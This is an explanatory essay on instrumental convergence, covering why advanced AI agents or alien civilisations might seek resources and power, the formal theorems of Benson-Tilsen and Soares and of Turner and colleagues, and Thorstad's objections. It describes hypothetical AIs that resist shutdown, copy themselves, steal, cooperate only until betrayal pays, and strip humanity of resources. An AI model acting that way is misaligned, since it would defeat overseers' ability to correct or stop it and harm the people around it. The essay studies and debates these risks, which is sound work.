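# Resource-seeking in advanced agents and conflict between civilisations

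## What is being claimed, and what counts as hostility?

Resource-seeking means gathering matter, energy, territory and computing power to serve some further aim. Many writers on artificial intelligence hold that almost any sufficiently capable agent has reason to do this, whatever it ultimately wants. Some writers on extraterrestrial life worry about alien societies on similar grounds. If the claim is right, a machine or species that grows powerful enough will tend to spread outwards, and its neighbours may have cause for alarm even if it bears them no ill will. The claim matters for how people should build powerful machines and for older questions, such as whether it is wise to send radio messages to the stars.

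### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that chooses its actions for the results it expects from them. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined an intelligent system in much the same way, as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He added that he didn't care what the goal was or what kind of program chose the actions. A person is an agent in this sense, and so, more loosely, is a government.

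A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps with another goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with aeroplane passengers. Nearly all of them bought a ticket because they wanted to get somewhere, so it would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy buying tickets.

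A resource is anything that widens the range of things an agent can do. Omohundro's basic list is space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model that also counts technology, because it makes new actions possible, and the means of travelling to a previously unreachable region.

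A civilisation here means any agent or society able to act on the scale of a planet or beyond. It may be biological, artificial or a mixture, so a single machine in control of a planet would count as one. Humanity already qualifies. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) notes that greenhouse gases are changing the spectrum of light a distant observer would see from Earth. An expander is a civilisation that keeps taking new territory for as long as it can.

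### Two theses about goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form by combining two theses.

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could be highly skilled at these and want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. He allows some exceptions, such as that a very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also leaves open the possibility that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, since a machine might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

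This thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely they are to exist. On likelihood, Bostrom distinguishes aliens from machines. Aliens presumably evolved, so it would not be very surprising if they cared about food, injury or their offspring. If they are social, they may also care about reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

Even if final goals can vary this freely, the instrumental convergence thesis makes it partly possible to predict what an unknown agent will do. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals. Bostrom calls some instrumental goals convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Resources are on his list, along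 with self-preservation, better technology, better thinking and the protection of one's goals from change.

In an example from Arbital, a traveller lands on a distant planet and finds a vast structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller can't tell whether the builders were making cars or computers, but can guess that they wanted to move energy efficiently, because almost any large project calls for that. The structure suggests that the builders had some purpose, without showing which one. This kind of inference holds only in the usual case, since someone who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down for timber, however useful timber may be for most other goals.

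### Where the idea came from

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised this worry before it had a name. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite his speculation that a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the task.

Omohundro turned this kind of story into a general argument. In an early paper, he listed resource acquisition among four drives that he expected in any self-improving system, along with efficiency, self-preservation and creativity (Omohundro, 2007). *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), printed in February 2008, gave the idea its name. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a lecture that March, he used a chess robot as his running example. Because the robot has been told to value only chess, he argued, it will resist being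 unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal what it needs. He wanted designers to build in human values from the start.

Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal among people in modern societies, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

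The idea had opponents from the beginning. Mark Waser argued in 2008, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention, that cooperation is as convergent as acquisition, so intelligent systems would be drawn towards ethical behaviour. The dispute continues in more technical form. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it predicts much, because often nobody can tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

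### Three routes to harm

Hostility here means readiness to destroy, dispossess or subjugate another civilisation, whether from malice, indifference or fear. This is wider than the ordinary sense, which suggests hatred, but it excludes accidents. For example, Baum and colleagues consider visitors who unintentionally bring a disease to Earth. Such visitors might be catastrophic without being hostile.

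A malicious agent wants harm for its own sake. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what other agents want, at least under some conditions. One of their examples is a vengeful agent, which values harming those who wronged it whether or not the punishment will deter anyone. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers the most extreme form of spite unlikely, in which an agent acts as though its only aim were to make another agent's life go as badly as possible. He worries more about milder spite, because it makes a destructive fight seem less bad to the spiteful side.

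Indifference requires no such feelings. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained that the machine doesn't hate anyone, but human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving people alive would mean fewer paperclips.

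An agent can care about people and still harm them to get resources, if something else it cares about outweighs them. Baum and colleagues describe aliens who value all lives equally, including human ones, and who conclude that Earth's resources would support more lives if humans were out of the way. The result for humans would be the same as if the aliens did not care about them.

Fear can lead one side to attack because of what the other might do later. Baum and colleagues imagine a civilisation that watches humanity's rapid growth, decides that this growth will one day threaten others, and strikes while humans still live on one planet and are easy to destroy. If both sides reason like this, they may fight even though both would prefer peace. This situation is usually called a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, though "first-strike trap" is a plainer name.

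Bostrom mentions two of the routes, fear and indifference, in a footnote about how a superintelligent machine might regard people: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Similar motives appear much earlier in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which traces quarrels among men to competition, diffidence (meaning distrust) and glory. These lead men to invade for gain, safety and reputation respectively. Competition corresponds roughly to indifference, and diffidence to fear. Glory is a poorer match for malice, because a man who fights over an insult may want respect more than he wants his enemy to suffer.

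Resource-seeking leads most directly to harm through indifference. It can also add to fear, because there is reason to worry about a neighbour that keeps growing. It does little to explain malice, which would need a separate origin in an agent's evolution or training.

### The inference in four steps

The path from an agent's goals to an attack on another civilisation has four steps.

1. More resources help with almost any goal.
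2. So advanced agents will pursue resources without limit.
3. So they will come up against what others hold.
4. So they will take it by force, instead of trading, sharing or going around.

Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, would give the whole chain only about a 40% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but a conclusion can be doubtful even when each step looks likely.

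*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) is mainly about the gap between steps 1 and 2. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement combines the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals with the claim that agents will actually pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent that does seek power may also want only a modest amount, just as very few people who want a salary also want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that a case for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

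Step 2 also has a more mundane gap, because an action can help an agent reach its goal without being the best way to reach it. In the example from Arbital's entry, a $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Bostrom grants that an agent without efficient technology for reaching distant resources may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it uses. A defender of the argument therefore has to justify the words "without limit" in step 2.

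Step 3 depends less on motives than on distances and on who else is out there. Bostrom describes a machine colonising much of the observable universe, but he explicitly assumes that no intelligent life already lives there. On that assumption, the machine could expand for billions of years and take nothing from anyone beyond its home planet. Baum and colleagues raise the possibility that very rapid growth is unsustainable, so that expanders collapse before they get far. For an AI built on Earth, though, step 3 follows almost automatically, because the machine would start out surrounded by other people's property.

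Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists the ways an agent can get resources from others as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Wanting resources does not determine which of these an agent will choose. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, agents trade and cooperate until force would bring them more. Step 4 therefore depends on the balance of strength and how much they would lose by fighting. Omohundro would add two restraints: goals that include some concern for others, and a legal order like the one that usually keeps human sociopaths from doing harm. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition concerns an agent with no serious rivals, and he concedes that rivals complicate it in ways that nobody fully understood when he wrote.

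If any of the four steps fails, we can no longer claim that danger follows from resource-seeking alone. An advanced civilisation could still be a dangerous neighbour. A malicious one could be dangerous even if all four steps failed, and a frightened one could be dangerous without the third, since it might attack a neighbour whose territory it has no use for.

This reasoning applies to any agent that expands, whether artificial or biological, including a well-meaning one. Yudkowsky observes, in a passage in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, that a galaxy full of happy beings takes matter and energy to build, just as paperclips do. Humans already gather far more than their bodies require, and Bostrom attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence. Baum and colleagues point out that humans have also destroyed many other species as they expanded. They advise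 humanity against looking like a rapid expander, and count the risk of alarming a distant observer as a further, minor reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

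## Why would almost any goal give an agent reason to gather resources?

An agent with more energy than it needs can leave the extra unused, so having extra never makes its best plan worse. If a better plan needs more energy than the agent has, extra energy can make that plan possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that resources "are never detrimental". This doesn't show that extra energy is worth the effort of getting it. Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that it usually would be, though Omohundro considers a machine surrounded by other agents, while Bostrom considers one with no serious rivals.

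### Omohundro's chess robot

In a 2013 article, Omohundro describes a chess robot with a utility function, a numerical score for how much it wants each outcome. The score rises only when the robot wins games against good players. The robot therefore wants computing power to search for moves, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It could get these by breaking into computers and robbing banks, and its utility function doesn't penalise either crime.

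The robot would also have reason to acquire resources quickly, because it could use them for longer and could keep others out by arriving early. Omohundro infers that such a system would search for more resources. Since most resources lie beyond Earth, he expects it to explore space and try to reach each region first.

Like the paperclip maximiser, the robot doesn't need ill will to be dangerous. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the danger to losing at chess against a program that doesn't feel competitive.

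The story assumes that the robot is a consistent maximiser, and Omohundro argued for this assumption too. In his 2008 talk, he imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and other people could profit from the confusion. Omohundro argued that such inconsistency is a disadvantage in competition, both in markets and in evolution. A machine able to rewrite itself would remove even the weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. It would end up maximising expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

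Bostrom doubts that the pressure is so general. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding somewhat incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest for agents with many sharp competitors, and gives less reason to think that a machine without any would become a perfect maximiser.

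Designers might try to forbid the robot's crimes one at a time. Omohundro's chapter *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (Self-Aware Systems, 2012) explains that he expected this to fail because each rule would block one way of getting money without removing the robot's reason for wanting it. If the designers gave the robot a strong aversion to standing within ten feet of a cash machine, it might rob people from just outside that distance. If they taught it that stealing money is wrong, it might steal something else, and if they ruled out force, it might hire people to use force on its behalf.

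Omohundro counted on the law as one restraint. A robot that cared only about chess could still obey the law if breaking it would mean fewer games. This works only while somebody can enforce the law. He also wanted designers to build in cooperative goals, which would not depend on enforcement.

Fighting also drains both sides' resources. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a conflict in which each agent makes its own structure and behaviour so complicated that its opponent must waste resources on sensing and modelling it. Omohundro calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction", and it gives both sides a reason to agree to peace. Some weaker agents could also survive beside stronger ones, since setting a hard problem seems to be much easier than solving one. That step relies on an unproved conjecture in computer science that P does not equal NP.

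The 2012 chapter adds a device that Omohundro calls energy encryption. An agent stores its energy in a form that looks like useless disorder to anyone without the key, and deletes the key if it is attacked. A thief would get nothing, so it would do better to trade. But Omohundro accepts that an agent with a large enough advantage in resources could take over a weaker one. Law and the prospect of losses in a fight do least to restrain the agents that would do the most damage.

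### Bostrom's machine without rivals

Bostrom considers this extreme case. He calls an agent a singleton if it faces no significant rivals and can decide global policy alone. He argues that advanced technology would change both how valuable resources are to such an agent and how hard they are to acquire. He therefore calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a singleton, with nobody to impress, would want only enough computers to run its own mind and perhaps some virtual scenery.

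The value of a resource depends on what its owner can do with it. Uranium ore was worth little before anyone could split an atom. With mature technology, Bostrom argues, an agent could use space, time, matter and free energy for almost any purpose. It could run its mind faster or for longer, create new lives or whole civilisations (physical or simulated), keep backups of itself, and surround everything with defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet's resources.

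Gathering distant resources would take less effort with a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The builder would need only one successful probe, whose descendants could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe. If physics and engineering permit this, even a slight benefit from distant resources would justify the launch.

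Bostrom tests the argument on goals that seem to need few resources. One of his imaginary agents cares only about what happens on its home planet. The agent doesn't value distant matter for its own sake, but it could use that matter to build computers that work out better ways of arranging the planet, and to keep strengthening the planet's defences. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, but getting more resources also keeps getting easier, so the process could go on indefinitely.

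An even more modest agent wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, and another inspection would make it 99.99% sure. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers even this tiny gain to none, so it would inspect again and gather resources for further inspections. Bostrom adds that this holds only if gathering the resources has no downside that matters to the agent and no other action offers higher expected utility. If the agent minds using energy even slightly, further inspections will eventually stop being worthwhile.

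An agent might also discount the future exponentially, so that every year of delay reduces the value of a resource by the same percentage. The speed of light limits how quickly its territory can grow, so the discount eventually reduces the value of resources faster than the territory grows. The resources it will collect in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to it today. One might infer that it would stop expanding at some point.

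Bostrom replies that discounting also shrinks the cost of launching a probe in the distant future. Let a probe cost C and return resources worth V after d years, and let δ be the fraction of its value that a resource keeps with each year of delay. A launch in year T is then worth δᵀ(δᵈV − C) today. This amount shrinks as T grows, but if it is positive for a launch now, it stays positive for a later one. So if launching a probe is worthwhile now, launching a similar one in a hundred million years will be worthwhile then.

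Discounting still matters because of the delay d between spending resources on a probe and collecting the returns. At 5% a year, a return that takes a century to arrive must be about 170 times the resources spent to be worthwhile. A chain of self-replicating probes might easily achieve that, but a very impatient agent might never begin. Bostrom accepts that a high enough discount rate could stop a singleton from developing some technologies at all.

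He places other limits on the argument. It assumes an uninhabited universe and no serious rivals. He points out that a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise if other agents have already secured the resources within reach. Mere uncertainty about whether powerful rivals exist would also complicate the reasoning. An agent might even suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and its reasons for action would then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in.

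None of these limits protects people who live beside a singleton. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might behave well for years because cooperating with humans produces more digits. If it predicted that destroying humanity would produce more, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its earlier cooperation would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

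### A mathematical version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into mathematical form to find out which assumptions it needs. They were partly responding to people who held that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They point out that someone playing a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its next move. They hoped to predict the outcome of an agent's plans in the same way, without knowing the plans.

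Their model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action there. The state and the action together determine the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, each of which it can allocate to only one region at a time. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them to the pool or add new ones to it. Regions affect one another only through this pool.

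After a finite number of steps the agent halts and adds up its score:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent places on the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total value. If Uᵢ is the same for every possible state of region i, the agent is indifferent to that region and acts there only for the sake of other regions.

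At a given step, the agent puts resources Rᵢ into region i and gets back Rᵢ′. An action is null if Rᵢ′ ⊆ Rᵢ, so the agent gets back nothing new. An action preserves resources if Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ′, so the agent gets back everything it put in. A cheap lunch is a sequence of actions in one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is not null, so the agent recovers what it put in and gains something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no initial resources.

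Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of what they call a "cheap lunch". The panels take energy to make and later generate at least that much. By the strict definition, they count as a cheap lunch only if one time step is long enough to include both making the panels and generating that energy back. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if the plan leaves enough resources free to supply what the cheap lunch uses.

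Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i. If the agent has an optimal plan, and a cheap lunch compatible with that plan is available in region i, then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action there. To prove this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares take an optimal plan that leaves the region alone and add the cheap lunch to it. The rest of the plan still works because any resources borrowed for the lunch are returned, and the total score stays the same because the agent doesn't care about region i. The agent can therefore take the lunch without lowering its score, though doing so may not raise it.

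Theorem 2 covers the case where extra resources would let the agent score higher. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without extra resources. Suppose that with extra resources it could follow a plan b there with U(b) > u, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region i would provide what b needs. Then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region i, because leaving the region alone would result in a lower score.

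Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about region i. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the best and the worst that the region could be in the agent's eyes:

Δuᵢ = max |Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s′)|

If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, every optimal plan again includes a non-null action in region i. An optimal plan can leave region i alone only if the agent's concern for the region is at least as large as the gain available elsewhere.

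Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics isn't difficult, and that anyone who found Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are also weaker than they may sound, because a non-null action takes something new out of a region, but not necessarily much. They needed an example to show an agent taking nearly everything from a region.

### The Bit Universe

Their example is a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a short row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much the agent cares about each region.

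Suppose there are two regions with three bits each. Region a holds 000, and the agent scores 1 point for each 1 there. Region h, where the humans live, holds 010, and its bits don't affect the agent's score.

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to find energy inside a. It burns one bit, which gives X00, and spends the energy on changing another, which gives X10. One 0 remains, but the agent could get the energy to change it only by burning the 1 it has just made. Its best score is therefore 1. If it instead burns all three bits in h, leaving XXX, it gets three units of energy, turns a into 111 and scores 3. It does this without any hostility to the inhabitants of h, and would burn three uninhabited bits just as readily.

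Now suppose that each 1 in h, which starts as 010, counts for 2 points. The agent burns two bits of a and uses the energy to change the two 0s in h to 1s, making it 111 for the maximum score of 6. But 111 may suit the inhabitants of h no better than XXX.

More generally, let each 1 in h count for w points. The scores of the agent's three main options depend on w as follows.

| Points per 1 in h | Leave h at 010 | Burn h to XXX | Rewrite h as 111 |
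|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| w | 1 + w | 3 | 3w |

Leaving h alone is never best, because burning it is better whenever w is below 2 and rewriting it is better whenever w is above 0.5. In this world, the agent therefore won't leave a region as its inhabitants had it, whether or not it cares about them.

The result depends heavily on what the agent cares about. This agent wants 1s and doesn't care about the inhabitants' arrangement. If it instead gave 5 points to h for being exactly 010 and none for any other state, leaving h alone would score 6 and burning it would score 3, so the agent would leave it alone. The general model allows for such an agent, and Theorem 3 gives the threshold. Outside resources would raise the score in region a from 1 to 3, so the agent will leave the existing arrangement alone if it values it at more than 2 points.

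Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent might have the right kind of concern, but they think this is unlikely to happen by accident, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences would have formed independently of them.

### What the model leaves out

The model contains a single maximiser, which always finds the best possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient and that no real machine could do the calculation. They expect a powerful but imperfect agent to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but we can't tell from their theorems which real systems would work it out.

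The sharp borders between regions are another simplification, since physics has no such borders. Adding up separate scores for each region also excludes any agent that cares how regions compare, such as one that wants them to be equally well off.

The maximiser predicts how other agents will react and treats their reactions only as part of how the region works. Trade and theft are two actions with different yields, and the maximiser picks whichever leads to the better total. If the inhabitants of h could make the maximiser lose enough resources by robbing them, theft would no longer be a "cheap lunch" and the theorems would not apply.

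Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that humans could count on this against a much stronger machine. They also reject the suggestion, which they attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules. Even if the asteroids offered far more energy, a machine could take both. Anyone who expects it to spare the Earth has to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yielded.

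This reply does not establish when the machine would turn to the Earth. In the model, only the final state affects the score, so an agent short of equipment could work on a rich site first and a poor one later without lowering its score. A real machine might likewise leave a poor site alone for a long time. That would delay the danger to Earth without removing it, and Earth would be a convenient first site for a machine built there.

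### Thorstad's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines both this model, which Thorstad calls the Regional Allocation Model, and later theorems about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. In his version of the Bit Universe, only 1s yield energy and the score counts at every step, but his objections don't depend on these small changes.

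Thorstad finds the theorems about indifferent agents plausible but not very informative. As an example of indifference, he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He thinks everyone already knew that a powerful machine with no concern for people would treat them badly. Proponents of the argument still need to show that a wide variety of agents would behave this way, including agents that do care about people.

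Theorem 3 is supposed to cover those agents, but Thorstad replies that it describes an ordinary trade-off. Most decision-makers sometimes move resources from one place to another, and often they should. For example, a government that taxes one region to build a hospital in another has taken a non-null action. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the alarming claim that a superintelligent agent is likely to meet a trade-off that permanently disempowers humanity, and likely to judge it worthwhile.

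Moral philosophers have long worried about theories that would sacrifice some people for a larger total, and Thorstad lists some of their remedies. An agent might accept absolute limits on what it may do to others, or give extra weight to whoever is worst off. It might also be averse to risk, or have a utility function with an upper limit, so that huge gains elsewhere stop adding to its utility. Thorstad asks why a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would have a mind too simple for any of these, which he calls the wise fool problem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could answer with the orthogonality thesis, since great skill at planning is compatible with very simple goals. But showing that such a mind is possible doesn't explain why anyone should expect it, which is what Thorstad is asking.

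Thorstad also asks who sets the weights. In the Bit Universe, someone outside the model decides how much region h counts. In real life, that would presumably be the machine's human designers, who would have every reason to give it a high weight. The agent would then move resources into the human region, which he considers "not obviously a bad thing".

In the worked example, the agent with a weight of 2 moved resources into h and overwrote everything the inhabitants had. A high weight helps people only if the designers have attached it to something people want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is the hard part, because human preferences are so complicated. Thorstad agrees that the point is important but says that neither the theorems nor the rest of their paper gives it much support. They disagree about how hard it is to build a machine with the right goals, which theorems about cheap lunches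 can't settle.

Thorstad also suggests simple safeguards. A machine could estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². It could also ignore any act for which γ falls below a fixed threshold. If an act has a γ of 0.01 and a utility of 500, multiplying by γ leaves it with 5, which still beats a harmless act worth 3. Multiplying by γ² reduces it to 0.05, but an act with the same γ and a high enough utility would still be chosen. Only a threshold can exclude such an act however high its utility, and like the other safeguards, it relies on the machine estimating human judgement accurately. Thorstad grants that there is much to say in reply to these proposals, but argues that the theorems give no reason to think they would fail.

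Thorstad's remaining objection is that the agent in the model has no morality. He notes that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody should assume that a superintelligence would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. The chess robot might understand this and still not care, because its utility function gives it no weight. Thorstad accepts that such a machine is possible, but he thinks anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that real machines would be like this.

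## Do the theorems show that most agents would seek power?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model follows one agent with one set of preferences. A claim about most agents covers many possible goals, so it requires a way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to clarify a dispute between writers who expected intelligent machines to seek power and critics who thought this expectation came from treating machines like people.

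### Power as average attainable reward

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent's actions move the world from one state to another, sometimes partly by chance, and a reward function R gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, since a reward that arrives one step later counts only γ times as much. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

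Power, on their account, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They define the power of a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy would earn starting from s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

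Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose the better of two states and remain there, its power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, it is 3/4. Extra options raise the average because the agent can pick whichever suits its goal.

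The result depends on which goals are averaged. If shutdown were the only thing the agent could want, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that would hold whichever goals they started with.

### Shuffling the rewards

In one example, an agent can end up in any of four states: Off, A, B and C. Off is shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The agent can reach A, B or C only by staying on, and can then remain for ever in whichever it reaches.

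Any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. If the agent cares about its long-run average reward, three quarters of these assignments favour staying on. With a thousand end states, the figure would be 99.9%.

The general proof swaps rewards between states. If an assignment of rewards makes Off the best state, exchanging the rewards of Off and A gives an assignment that makes A the best state. Two different assignments remain different after the exchange, so at least as many assignments favour A as favour Off. Further assignments favour B or C.

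The theorems define "most reward functions" by grouping reward functions into families, each containing every way of rearranging the same rewards among the states. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every family, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its reverse. For example, a function that rewards only being off belongs to a family of four, and the other three members reward only A, only B or only C. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each rearrangement counts equally, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

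A larger example is the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final state that never changes, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore favour not dying straight away, although most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

The result depends on how patient the agent is. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state. In the four-state example, it would compare Off with the state immediately after staying on, and with random rewards, each would be equally likely to have the higher reward. Turner and colleagues prove some results for every discount rate, but these require symmetries that few environments have.

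The more powerful option is also not always the better one. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with a power of 2/3. The first state keeps open every option that the second does, and more. But going there is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

### From staying on to taking resources

The theorems establish a tendency to avoid shutdown and keep options open, but not a tendency to take things from anyone else. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the best policies of a patient agent would tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies would disempower others. They also warn that they haven't proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. The theorems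 cover optimal policies in worlds that the agent can observe completely, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

Thorstad thinks the theorems fall far short of supporting the alarming conclusion. Power can be useful to an agent that won't pursue it, just as a bank's money would be useful to Thorstad even though he wouldn't rob the bank. An agent that does pursue power may still not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

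A machine can resist being switched off without wanting to rule humanity. A machine that did want to rule humanity would have reason to resist, which would help to explain why people couldn't easily stop it. Resisting shutdown would lead a machine to seek that much power if disempowering humanity were its only way to stay on, but Thorstad finds no argument for that in the paper.

He considers two ways to fill the gap. One is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will want as many resources as it can get. He replies that disempowering humans could also close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent might also value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

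The other way is to say that the agent seeks power and that this is dangerous in itself. But in the formula, power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek this kind of power to save the whales.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about agents by counting rearranged goals. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

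If we replace the Off state in the four-state example with a Dreamland of nine states, nine of the agent's twelve possible end states are in Dreamland, so three quarters of goals favour going there. The same method that predicted resistance to shutdown now predicts that most agents will go to Dreamland.

Thorstad argues that either response to this is awkward for the theorists. If they accept the prediction, designers can easily remedy the danger by telling their machines about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unlikely, because that argument depends on the number of states determining what the agent will do.

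A defender of the theorems could reply that real goals probably do treat the dream states as equivalent, and distinguish many more states of the outside world. That seems reasonable, since people rarely build machines to care about the details of what the machines imagine. But it is an assumption about what agents want, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need so few such assumptions.

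### Goals that an agent could easily have had

The rearrangements matter only if an agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad, using himself as an example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, 18 would make him prefer a crime. This doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn about morality rather than from a random draw. Adding more crimes to the list wouldn't have made him much more likely to commit one.

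He thinks the same could be true of a machine trained in reasonably well-chosen, if imperfect, conditions. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They would expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power if they knew nothing else about it, but they accept that designers usually try to specify a good one, though it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard depends on how training works, which their model doesn't include.

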